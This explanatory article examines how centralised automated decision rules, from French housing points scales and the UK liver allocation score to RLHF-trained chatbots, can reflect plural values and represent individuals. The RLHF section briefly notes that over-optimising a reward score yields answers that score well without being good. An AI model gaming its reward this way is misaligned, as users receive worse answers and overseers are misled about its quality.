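# Pluralism and individual representation in centralised automated decision-making

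## What is a centralised automated decision, and where do people's values enter it?

Centralised automated decision-making is the use of one fixed procedure, run on a computer, to decide cases for a large population. Housing offices order their waiting lists this way, lenders screen borrowers, and health services match donor organs to patients. AI chatbot companies do something similar when they use a single trained model to answer questions from very many people. The people subject to such a procedure disagree about what matters and how much. Pluralism and individual representation concern how far one procedure can reflect their differing values, and how far it can take account of each person as an individual.

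A *decision rule* is any fixed procedure that turns a case into a decision or an answer, such as a points table on paper or a neural network. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three ways institutions automate decisions. They write down a policy and have software apply it, train a model to imitate their staff's past judgements, or search data for patterns that predict some outcome and act on the predictions. The chapter compares all three to a bureaucracy rather than a single human mind, because offices with formal procedures made most such decisions before computers did.

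Decision-making is *centralised* when one decision rule, or a few near-identical ones, is used to decide cases for a large population. Many employers buying near-identical screening software would count. Liver transplants in Britain are a clear example. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes how the health service replaced regional matching with one national score in 2018. The score is used to allocate about half of all donor livers, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. A patient with a low score has no other scheme through which to seek one of those livers.

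### Allocating and answering

Some decision rules allocate scarce goods, such as jobs, homes and donor livers, so one applicant's gain can be another's loss. Credit is a looser case, since a bank can usually make one more loan. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) worked out how one category's gain affects another when an agency serves people strictly in order of category. If a city has 100 homes, 60 applicants in the top category and 80 in the next, then by their formula everyone in the top category gets a home, and the other 80 each have a 50% chance of getting one of the remaining 40. If ten new applicants enter the top category, they all get homes, and the chance in the category below drops to 37.5%.

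People have reason to disagree about a chatbot's values, even though it answers one user at a time and a good answer to one user takes nothing from the next. The company has to choose default behaviour for all users, and the answers also reach people who never typed a question. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that helps a doctor write clinical notes. The patient has a stake in the notes but doesn't use the model. She is one of the *affected people*, meaning those whose lives the decisions affect, whether or not they use the system or had a say in it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that once a model's decisions affect more than one person, setting its behaviour becomes a problem of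 social choice, the theory of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

### A city's housing list

A hypothetical city has far more applicants for social housing than homes, and it ranks all the applicants with one model. Residents disagree over whether need, waiting time or local ties should count most. Amina lives in a shelter with her son, came to the city recently and applied last year. Bruno has waited nine years in a cramped flat. Clara has lived and worked in the city all her life and can barely pay her rent. The model scores each of them out of ten on the three criteria and takes a weighted average in which one criterion counts double.

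| Applicant | Need | Waiting | Local ties | Score if need counts double | Score if waiting counts double | Score if ties count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 10 | 1 | 3 | **6.0** | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Bruno | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.0 | **6.25** | 4.75 |
| Clara | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.75 | 5.0 | **6.25** |

The facts are the same in every column, and each weighting houses a different person.

French local authorities face this choice in practice, because a 2018 law requires more than 400 of them to score housing applications by points. Agam's *La cotation de la demande de logement social en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2026), a survey by an urban planning agency, compares 18 of these scales in one region. Most give their highest mark to households with a legally enforceable claim to housing, which a mediation commission grants to people in serious need. Yet an applicant can get three times as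 many points for living and working locally as for that status in Nice, and 2.2 times as many in greater Avignon. Fifteen of the 18 scales reward waiting; some do so only after two or three years, while one gives a point every two months. These systems are simpler and less automatic than the invented city's model, since officials set the points by hand and a committee makes the final choice with the score as advice, but they involve the same disagreement about what should count most.

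### The points at which values enter

Values are most visible in the weights, but somebody also has to choose the *target*, the outcome a model learns to predict, and that choice may matter more. Suppose the city measures need by predicting who will enter an emergency shelter within a year. A woman who has slept on her sister's sofa for six years, and will probably keep doing so, gets a low score. Officials may have chosen that target only because shelters keep records.

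This choice can matter a great deal, as the liver scheme shows. The health service considered giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient who would live longest with it, or to the one who would gain the most extra life from it. All are respectable goals, but as the British Liver Trust explains, they "would each pick a different person". The service chose the gain in life, but long-run survival data were hard to get, so the score covers only the next five years. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* explains how this limit affects younger patients. They are more likely than older patients to survive five years without a transplant and about as likely to survive five years with one, so their predicted gain is small, even though they may gain decades of life from a transplant.

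A patient group had pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The health service later told critics that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years. That refutes the claim that no young patient could come top, but it does not address the effect of the five-year cap. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the one it replaced. A review has since recommended a score based on need, without age as an unadjusted factor, according to *NLOS*, the patient charity PSC Support's September 2025 response to the draft. The work is now moving to implementation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

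In the liver case, the target was a poor stand-in for the service's stated goal. Sometimes the goal itself is in dispute, and it can be hard to tell which problem one is looking at. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American health system that used patients' predicted costs to find those who would benefit from extra care. The model underrated the needs of Black patients, who cost less than equally sick white patients because of disparities in the care they sought and received. A better target would fix this if the health system wanted to help the sickest patients, but if it wanted to save money, the target suited the goal and the objection is to the goal itself. Residents who disagree about need, waiting and local ties mostly disagree about the goal, so better data will not settle their argument.

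The *features* are the facts about a case that the rule takes in. In one American benefits system, described in the same chapter, assessors were asked whether a sick person had any foot problems, and one assessor entered "no" for an amputee. Convenience also affects which features are used. In the French region, clerks must enter an authority's own criteria by hand, so several authorities kept such criteria to a minimum. Others still used them, including one that gives points to "Poulidor" applicants, named after a cyclist who always finished second, because a committee has already ranked them second or third for a home.

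The trade-offs include how a rule shares out the effects of shortage, as well as the weights in the table. If the city reserves 60 of the 100 homes in the earlier example for the upper category and 40 for the lower, everyone's chance is at first the same as under strict ranking. If ten more people then enter the upper category, the chance there falls to about 86%, while the lower category's chance stays at one in two. Under Moon and Guha's assumptions, a group's growth reduces its own members' chances when shares are fixed, whereas under strict ranking it reduces the chances of whoever is at the cut-off below.

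When a model learns its weights from data, nobody chooses them directly; the training procedure sets them to predict a target as well as possible. One advantage is that officials must name the target, which handwritten rules let them avoid. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose study the textbook chapter discusses, found that housing authorities placed veterans above households with particularly heavy rents and rarely made the reasons explicit. The drawback is that several goals have to fit into one number. Need may be predictable, at least roughly, but nobody can predict what the city owes to somebody who has waited nine years, so the city will have to weight that by hand.

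Some rules take their values from people's judgements, so it matters whose judgements are used. A model trained to imitate past caseworkers picks up the caseworkers' views. When a model learns from paid annotators, Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often decide which values the annotators are to apply, so the model does not simply pick up the annotators' own views.

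How the judgements are combined matters just as much. Suppose the city asks its residents which criterion should count double, and 40% choose need, 35% waiting and 25% local ties. If the city uses the largest group's weights, Amina comes first. If it averages everybody's weights instead, the same preferences put Bruno first with 5.4, Clara second with 5.2 and Amina last with 4.8. The city has to use some *aggregation rule*, which is a method for turning many people's preferences into one choice or one decision rule.

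Finally, somebody has the power to change the rule. According to the Ministère du Logement's *La cotation des demandes de logement social* (2023), local authorities in France adopt the points scale after consulting landlords, communes and associations that speak for tenants and for people without adequate housing, and the state's prefect can demand changes. Applicants have a right to know the criteria, the weights and their own score, but this doesn't give them a vote on the scale. In several places, state officials have refused to let authorities award points for all four standard kinds of local tie at once. Wider participation takes time. Stanford HAI, a university institute, recounts that the American kidney allocation rule went through several public debates after a rewrite began in 2003, and Narayanan and colleagues note that a far worse rule stayed in force for the decade the process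 took.

### Training from human feedback

Developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour through *training from human feedback* (RLHF, for "reinforcement learning from human feedback"), not by writing a points table. This training adjusts a model so that it produces the outputs people prefer in comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook whose latest version dates from November 2026, treats RLHF as the core of a now broader set of techniques. Developers start with a model that can already produce text and follow instructions, then proceed in three steps.

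1. **Comparisons.** An annotator reads a question and two answers from the model, and picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices.
2. **Reward model.** Developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each possible answer a score. They tune it so that the answers annotators picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the chance that a person picks one answer over another to the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one about 73%, a gap of two about 88%.
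3. **Adjustment.** The chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives essentially this account. Developers also add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because optimising too hard for the score produces answers that score well without being good. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both variants and lists disagreement among annotators as a separate issue.

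A user might ask whether it was fair that a newcomer from a shelter got a flat before the user's cousin, who had waited nine years. One answer explains the case for putting need first. Another sympathises with the cousin and explains the case for the queue. An annotator who picks the first may find it clearer or may agree with it about housing, but only the choice is recorded. Developers commonly pool everyone's choices without recording who made which, and the mathematical method they use largely determines what happens to minority views.

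### Preference, value, interest and utility

A choice between two answers is evidence of a *preference*, a person's ranking of one option above another. It is much weaker evidence of the other things a decision rule might serve. A *value* is a standard by which a person judges what is good or right, for other people as well as herself. An *interest* is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not she knows it or asks for it. *Utility* is a number that a modeller attaches to an outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility for each action a model might take, that differences in utility govern her choices, and that the same numbers measure her welfare.

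In Bruno's case all four differ. The city lets him choose between a fourth-floor flat near his friends and a ground-floor flat across town, and he prefers the fourth floor. The building has no lift and his knee is getting worse, which he plays down, so the ground-floor flat is probably more in his interest. He also says that families in shelters should be housed first. That is one of his values, and a rule based on it would put Amina ahead of him, against his interest in getting out of his cramped flat soon. A modeller who fits utilities to his choice of flat will give the fourth floor the higher number. That number correctly describes his choice, but an official would be wrong to read it as a measure of how well Bruno will live there, or as his opinion on who should be housed first.

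Terms also change meaning between fields. In the liver scheme, "utility" means getting the most life out of a donated organ and is not based on anyone's choices. A score can also leave out an interest altogether. Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a chronic liver disease, told PSC Support that their time on the waiting list was "years lost". A score that counts only survival gives those years no weight, and the charity wants the new score to include quality of life.

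### Two demands on one rule

People ask two things of a rule like the city's. The first is that it treat everyone alike. The Ministère du Logement requires each French points scale to apply uniformly to every application in the territory it covers. Uniformity matters because when one caseworker is strict and another lenient, two people in the same position get different results for no reason that either could accept, and neither can plan around a decision that depends on who handles the file. Software removes this inconsistency better than any office manual.

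The other demand is that the rule treat each person according to their own values and circumstances. Adding features, such as a question about knees, could help the city account for circumstances, up to a point. But the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that even a very detailed assessment of someone still relies on comparing them with other people. A car insurer that monitors how one customer drives can price the risk only by looking at how often similar drivers crashed. Somebody will also always have a relevant fact that the form leaves out. Values are harder to account for, because Amina, Bruno and Clara might disagree about the weights in the city's model, and applying the same weights to all three takes a side in that disagreement. The city can't simply make exceptions as they come up, either. If a caseworker moves Bruno up the list because of his knee, somebody else moves down,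 and that person can fairly ask why the rule did not hold for both of them.

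## What does it mean for a decision rule to respect plural values?

If the city's weights favour one side in the disagreement between Amina, Bruno and Clara, it matters what kind of disagreement it is. Need, waiting time and local ties might be separate goods that no amount of thought could reduce to one. Or there might be a right answer that sensible people will never agree on. Or the problem might be that a single housing office decides for everybody. People use the word "pluralism" for all three ideas, and some also take it to mean that no answer is better than any other.

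### Four ideas that share a name

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one. Its opposite, monism, is the view that there is only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, utilitarians usually hold that only welfare or happiness has value in itself, and that friendship and knowledge matter because they contribute to it. A monist housing officer could treat need, waiting and local ties as rough guides to how much happier a home would make somebody. A pluralist would think that Bruno's nine years give him a claim even if the flat would do more for Amina. Unlike the monist, the pluralist then has to explain how the different values relate to each other.

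Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas most closely associated with this view, restated it in his last essay, *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (Berlin, 1998). He wrote that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". He thought these values were objective, because pursuing them is part of being human, and a person who does not pursue one of them can still understand why someone else would.

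*Reasonable pluralism* is John Rawls's term, from *Political Liberalism* (1993), for lasting disagreement about values among people who reason in good faith. Rawls thought free societies would always contain it, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and they have learned different things from their lives. This is a claim about people, and it leaves open what is valuable. A utilitarian can be sure that Amina should come first and still expect intelligent, well-meaning neighbours to keep disagreeing. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies hold together through ways of resolving conflict, despite differences that nobody can argue away. They reject the view that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding.

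*Pluralism of institutions* concerns who holds power. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it political pluralism, the position that diversity benefits a democratic society and that diverse groups should share power. Clara might want her neighbourhood to run its own housing list, whatever she thinks about the nature of value.

*Relativism* holds that no moral system is more correct than another. None of the other three ideas entails it. If need and waiting are both real values, a rule that ignores both is worse than a rule that takes account of one of them. People who disagree in good faith can still be mistaken. And one reason to spread power is to guard against error, which makes sense only if errors are possible. Berlin compared relativism to disagreeing about whether to take milk in coffee, and thought that toleration follows from pluralism but not from relativism.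 But he also held that people may have to fight values they understand perfectly well.

### Can incommensurable values share one score?

Value pluralism seems to pose a problem for the city's model. The argument is that need, waiting time and local ties have no common unit, but a weighted average adds them up as if they did, so the total measures nothing and the city should not rank people by it.

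Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) counts six ideas that have gone by the name "incommensurability". On her reading, Berlin meant that some values are incompatible, so that nobody can fully realise both justice and mercy. Incompatible values can still be scored, just as rent and food compete for the same money but both have prices. Chang reserves *incommensurable* for values that lack a cardinal scale, meaning units in which one could say how much more one is worth than another. She calls two things *incomparable* if no positive relation ranks them at all. Incommensurable things may still be comparable. For example, an official can put a family fleeing violence above a couple who want a spare room without being able to say by how many units. Chang notes that even Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that a stipulated unit might do for practical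 purposes. The city's points could be such a unit. They would have to put people in a defensible order, but they would not need to measure anything.

The argument has more force where the options may have no correct ranking. Philosophers usually defend the existence of such cases with the *small improvement argument*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good.

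The housing list contains a case like this. If all three criteria count equally, Bruno and Clara tie at 5.33. If Bruno then waits another month, his score rises slightly and he gets the home. A resident who could not choose between nine years in a cramped flat and a lifetime in the city will probably not think the extra month settles it. No single score can match that judgement, because if neither of two numbers is larger, they are equal, and any increase in one makes it the larger.

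Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some think one option really is better and we don't know which. John Broome and others think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang argues for a fourth relation, being *on a par*, in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. The explanation probably matters less to a housing office than to philosophers. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, which deals with a similar scarcity problem, uses a deliberately broad definition that covers many kinds of difficulty in comparing. Whichever account is right, the score produces a definite winner even when officials are in no position to name one.

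A defender of the score can reply that the city has to choose anyway. Whoever it houses, it has in effect traded one claim against another. An economist could estimate the implied weights from enough of its decisions, so it would be more honest to write them down. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Position*, a paper about language models. They argue that developers already trade helpfulness against harmlessness through the mix of training data or annotators' vague preferences. They would prefer to measure each objective separately and, if the measures must be combined, to use an explicit *commensurating function*, a formula that turns several measures into one number. They concede that most of machine learning is incompatible with the view that values cannot be traded off.

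But even if every choice gives something up, it does not follow that the chooser compared the options on a common measure. Raz thinks it is enough that the chosen option is not worse than the alternatives. Elizabeth Anderson imagines a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson argues that in ordinary moral thinking, the woman would consider what she owes to each of them and not compare their overall value. Chang objects that people sometimes have to make such comparisons, and she holds that a choice between incomparable options cannot be objectively rational. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that such a choice can be rational, on grounds that he thinks holders of Chang's general view could accept. The city could also draw lots between Bruno and Clara, in which case the outcome would reveal no weights.

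Freedom to go either way causes trouble over a long series of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who leaves music for a slightly worse legal career, then leaves law for a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each step seemed permissible, but she ends up worse off. A housing office that favoured long waits one week and local ties the next would be as inconsistent as one with a strict caseworker and a lenient one. Broome advises sticking to an earlier decision unless one is ready to repudiate it. Published weights commit a city to its earlier decision in much the same way, and this is probably the best defence of a single score. When Bruno loses, officials can tell him that the city decided how much local ties should count and has kept to that decision, but not that it measured Clara's claim and found it larger.

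### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A chatbot has more scope to reflect plural values than a housing list does, because it can give more than one answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three ways in which a model *M*, given a query *x*, can be pluralistic.

*Overton pluralism* means showing the range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety grounds. The set of all reasonable answers to *x* is the Overton window, *W*(*x*), a term from political science. The model is Overton-pluralistic if *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*), meaning it gives all of these answers and no others, either separately or combined in one response.

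*Steerable pluralism* means adopting a requested perspective. In addition to a query *x*, the model *M* takes an input *a* from a set *A* of attributes such as values, schools of thought or social groups. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if, for every *x* and every *a* in *A*, the response *M*(*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects *a*.

A model satisfies *distributional pluralism* if its answers match the spread of views in a population *G*. For any query *x*, it gives each answer *y* with the same probability as a randomly chosen member of *G* would.

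Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether Amina, Bruno or Clara should get the next flat. As before, 40% of the city would put need first, 35% waiting time and 25% local ties.

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot sets out the case for each of the three applicants but doesn't decide who gets the flat. This fits value pluralism fairly well, since the resident sees that need and waiting are separate considerations. It also fits reasonable pluralism, since she learns that her neighbours have arguments. But Rawls used "reasonable" to describe how people reason and deal with one another, whereas an answer can enter the Overton window through popularity alone. If the developer surveys the city and requires 30% support, the chatbot leaves out the case for local ties. If the developer sets the threshold very low, the chatbot presents weak views beside strong ones as though they were equally strong.

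A steerable chatbot names Bruno when asked to answer as someone who puts waiting time first. This helps people who already have an outlook and want to think within it. It does little for value pluralism, because each steered answer can still rest on a single value, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues warn that broadly drawn attributes can reduce a group to a stereotype. Steering also fails to resolve conflicts when people compete for the same thing. Amina would steer the housing model towards need, Bruno towards waiting time and Clara towards local ties, but only one of them can have the flat.

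If a distributionally pluralistic chatbot is asked a hundred times who should get a flat, it names Amina about forty times, Bruno thirty-five and Clara twenty-five. This accurately records how people disagree, which is useful for simulating a survey. It is very different from Berlin's pluralism, in which a value's standing does not depend on how many people hold it. A prejudice held by a tenth of the population turns up in a tenth of the answers unless the developer filters it out. Somebody also has to decide whether the population is the city's residents or the people on the waiting list. If the model were used to allocate flats, it would amount to a lottery in which Amina has a 40% chance, and the residents who put need first would hardly recognise that as their view.

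None of the definitions covers pluralism of institutions, because in each case one operator runs the model and fixes the window, the list of attributes or the population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues say that the modes can conflict and suit different uses. Whether developers can build models that meet the definitions is a separate, practical question.

### Disagreement within one person

In a survey, a resident who puts need first counts as one vote for need, even if she was torn. Flanigan and Si (2026) study this kind of conflict in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They define *internal pluralism* as one person judging a decision rule by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. They challenge two assumptions behind pairwise comparisons, which developers use to fit reward models and researchers have used to learn people's views on allocating kidneys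 and food aid. The first is that a person's choices between two outputs, made one case at a time, are enough to show how she wants the whole rule to behave, and the second is that she can always choose.

The running example is a rule that decides which of two groups a runaway trolley will spare. A person might have three priorities: save as many people as possible, save members of her family, and avoid concentrating harm on any protected group. The rule as a whole gets a score on each priority. For size, the score is the share of cases in which the rule spares the larger group. For family, it is the share in which the rule spares a group that includes a relative. For proportionality, the rule loses points according to the squared gap between each protected group's share of the harm and its ideal share. Each priority also has a weight, and the weights add up to one.

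Suppose one group is a thousand strangers and the other is her mother. Size favours the strangers and family favours the mother. Flanigan and Si keep a separate tally of the weighted evidence for each side. If both tallies are, say, 0.4, the total is 0.8 and the difference is zero, and she is in *conflict*. If the trolley must instead hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both tallies are near zero. The difference is again zero, but she is *indifferent*. A method that uses only the difference treats both choices as a coin toss.

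Proportionality raises another problem. Suppose most of the thousand strangers belong to a minority. Proportionality counts in favour of sparing them if the rule sacrifices that minority in most other cases, but in favour of sparing her mother if the rule nearly always spares the minority and lets the harm fall on her mother's group. The question she has to answer doesn't include this information, so she can't work out what her priority implies. Flanigan and Si call such a priority *inseparable*. Size and family are separable, because what they imply for this case doesn't depend on what the rule does elsewhere.

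Their first main theorem shows that score-based models of choice correspond exactly to the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever conflicted or indifferent. The correspondence holds in both directions, so a developer who fits a reward model with Bradley–Terry, the usual score-based formula, builds in both assumptions.

Another theorem concerns priorities that are *perfectly* inseparable. Half of the possible background rules (the ways of deciding all the other cases) make such a priority count for one option by some fixed amount, and the other half make it count for the other option by the same amount, so the contributions cancel. Removing the priority from the person's mind would change only the overall level of noise in her answers. If her other priorities are perfectly separable, a standard learner can therefore fit her answers perfectly with a model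 that leaves this one out. More data or a better learner will not help, because the answers are compatible with any weight on the missing priority from zero to just short of one.

One of their examples shows how bad the result can be. It can be pictured as two flats and two applicants, one of them the respondent's cousin. The respondent puts 90% of the weight on nobody being left out and 10% on helping relatives. When she is asked about the first flat alone, she has no idea who will get the second. Leaving nobody out would mean giving the first flat to whoever won't get the second, so that value favours neither applicant. Her small preference for family decides, and she names the cousin. The same happens with the second flat. The learner infers that she cares only about family and gives the cousin both flats. By her own weights, that rule scores 0.10, while a rule that gives each applicant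 one flat scores 0.95.

Inseparable priorities that do affect her comparisons can cause a different error in the learned rule. Suppose she thinks the first applicant should get 55% of the flats and the second 45%. By Flanigan and Si's formula, correcting a rule that gives everything to the second applicant is worth 0.60, and correcting one that gives everything to the first is worth 0.40. So she leans slightly towards the first applicant in every comparison, and the learned rule gives him all the flats.

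These are toy cases, and perfect inseparability is an extreme. The second theorem also assumes that a person answering a question gives no special weight to any particular background rule, but real people may well give one rule more weight than others. A resident who knows that the last ten flats went to newcomers will probably answer with that in mind. Her answers will then partly reflect her concern for balance, although a learner that assumes separability would wrongly record this concern as a view about Bruno. The basic difficulty remains, and it also applies to chatbots. An annotator who wants a chatbot not to favour one political party across all its answers can't convey this by picking the better of two replies about a tax.

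Flanigan and Si have some empirical evidence on whether people can always choose. They reviewed transcripts of an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, and eight did so on two or more of the choices. One participant, weighing ten more years for a parent against twenty for somebody without dependants, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

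The evidence on what happens when people are forced to answer comes from simulations. When simulated people who were torn fell back on a coin toss, their top priority or a bias towards people like themselves, the learner's estimates of their weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. The resulting rules lost at most 2.6% of the available utility on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst single case. Letting people report indecision reduced the error in the weights considerably. At a moderate level of indecision, after 100 questions, it was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for a learner that allowed only forced choices, even though the simulated people in this comparison answered exactly as that learner assumed. The simulated people also reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might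 say "I can't decide" to save effort.

They suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to work out the weights. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would not recover the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority. To find that weight, the city would have to ask about whole rules, perhaps by having residents choose between two ways of allocating a hundred flats.

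### Who chose the categories?

Residents who state their own priorities can at least name what matters to them, whereas a survey that offers need, waiting and local ties as the options has already partly decided which priorities count. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, objects that a model can produce plural outputs while using categories and measures that the affected people never chose. A chatbot might present the case for each of the three options fairly but never ask whether "local ties" should mean years of residence or, as Amina might prefer, having an aunt nearby who looks after her son.

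Mushkani calls the problem *ontological flattening* and sets four conditions for diagnosing it: the concept is contested or depends on its context; the system fixes it in a restricted category, measure or aggregation rule; disagreement and uncertainty disappear or are treated as noise; and the people affected have no real standing to contest or revise the result.

His three cases come from his own projects on city streets and public spaces. In one, participants produced 634 concepts for what makes a public space inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. The researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons of images and used majority votes to train an image generator. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original more often than the reverse, but many of their comparisons were neutral, and a method that learns from preferred and rejected images has no obvious way to use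 neutral answers. Another project used ratings of 60 locations to train a model that scored about 45,000 street images for inclusivity. Participants had linked inclusivity to belonging, acceptance and safety, which photographs capture poorly, so the scores could end up reflecting how attractive a street looks. In the third, twelve people labelled 100 scenes on 30 dimensions. On some dimensions they disagreed more than they would have by chance, so there was no stable answer to test a model against.

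A defender of plural outputs can point out that every decision rule needs categories. Mushkani agrees, and accepts simplification when its scope is limited, its reasons are recorded, dissent is preserved, and people can appeal or seek revision. The defender can add that the definition of Overton pluralism doesn't fix the categories. If a significant part of the city thinks "local ties" is the wrong idea, then saying so is a reasonable answer and belongs in the Overton window. The narrowing happens later, when a developer turns the definition into a survey with set options. This seems a good reply for a chatbot, which can put the objection into words, but a much weaker one for the housing model, whose form has no box for the aunt.

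Open categories also have drawbacks. Each change to the form reorders the queue and upsets people who had planned around the old order. Taking part in revisions takes time, and Mushkani thinks people should be paid for it. Somebody has to decide who counts as affected before those people can choose anything, so at least one category is always set before they take part. Some proposals should also be refused, such as a measure of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a risk.

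Mushkani presents the cases as illustrations and says that his proposed audit framework has not been shown to improve decisions. The image project is partial evidence against the complaint about categories, because participants supplied the original concepts and helped define the six criteria. The neutral judgements were at risk later, when the researchers turned people's comparisons into a majority vote.

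## What would it take for a model to represent a person, and whom do today's models represent?

The majority vote in Mushkani's image project drew on every participant's comparisons, but the resulting image generator may not have represented any of them. *Representation* means making a person's views or interests present in a decision they don't make directly. A councillor represents Clara by arguing for local ties at a meeting Clara doesn't attend. Researchers often call a model representative of a group when its answers resemble the group's, but political theorists mean several other things by the word.

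### Pitkin's kinds of representation

Most discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She distinguished formal, symbolic, descriptive and substantive representation, and divided the formal kind into authorisation and accountability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Representation*).

*Authorisation* is the process, such as an election, by which a representative obtains the position. The city council can authorise the housing model by voting to use it, in which case the residents who elected the council have authorised the model indirectly. Residents could also authorise it directly in a referendum. But training a model on ten thousand residents' opinions does not authorise it, just as conducting a poll does not give the pollster the right to govern.

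Some representatives have no authorisation. Wendy Salkin argues that somebody becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, and that this can happen without their knowledge. If a housing officer asks a chatbot what families in shelters want and treats the reply as the families' view, the chatbot plays much the same role, without Amina's agreement and perhaps without her ever finding out.

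Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of *accountability*. Representatives may have to explain what they did and why, or constituents may be able to punish them, usually by voting them out. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Residents have no vote on whether to keep it. The city can replace a bad model, but only the officials and the supplier have a job or a contract to lose. A model can be part of an accountable system, but only people can answer for its use. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymakers, accordingly requires a named person to answer for each decision to which a model contributed.

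The best case for calling a model a representative probably rests on another of Mansbridge's ideas. She thinks constituents often do better to choose a representative who already wants what they want than to monitor one who doesn't. Residents could likewise test several models and pick the one whose judgements they share. But the residents would have to choose the model themselves, and Mansbridge still expects a representative to explain her reasons to her constituents.

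*Symbolic representation* depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them, as many accept a monarch. A model would represent residents in this sense if they accepted it, regardless of how well it made decisions.

*Descriptive representation* is likeness, judged by how accurately the representative resembles the represented. Models have a better chance of achieving this than other kinds of representation, because developers can measure likeness and train for it. Pitkin objected that the descriptive view leaves "no room for representation as accountability". Even if a chatbot reproduced the city's spread of opinion exactly, the residents would not have appointed it and could not dismiss it. If a hard winter changed their minds, it would keep giving last year's opinions until somebody retrained it.

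Likeness can still be useful. Anne Phillips argues that representatives who belong to a neglected group raise interests that other people overlook, and a model trained on what people in shelters say might raise some of these interests too. Her other arguments apply less well to models. For example, she argues that a woman in office shows other women that they can lead, which requires the representative to be a woman.

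*Substantive representation* means acting in the interests of the people represented, and the test is how well the results serve them. A model with no information about Amina's opinions could meet this standard by getting her a home, provided somebody can say what her interests are, which is hard to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political scientists have found no agreed way to measure interests and have largely turned to expressed preferences instead.

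### Delegates and trustees

Interests and preferences can conflict, and theorists have long argued about what a representative should do when they do. A *delegate* follows the constituents' expressed preferences, while a *trustee* follows her own judgement of what is best. James Madison is most associated with the delegate view. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". A delegate would choose the fourth-floor flat for Bruno because he prefers it, while a trustee would choose the ground-floor flat because of his bad knee.

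Andrew Rehfeld thinks this contrast combines three separate questions: whether the representative aims at the good of everyone or only of some people, whose judgement she relies on, and how much the threat of punishment influences her. The housing model shows why it helps to separate them, because it serves the whole city, as Burke wanted, but applies weights that other people chose, as a delegate would.

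Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles on four language models. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 Americans with detailed biographies, and then had each model vote on policies on these people's behalf. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much a "yes" and a "no" would benefit the person in the short term and in the long term. In one version, the researchers combined the estimates for each option with a weight α between 0 and 1:

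*U* = α × *u*(short) + (1 − α) × *u*(long)

Suppose the model gives "yes" 40 points in the short term and 80 in the long term, and gives "no" 60 and 50. If α is 0.8, "no" wins 58 to 48. If α is 0.2, so that the long term matters more, "yes" wins 72 to 52.

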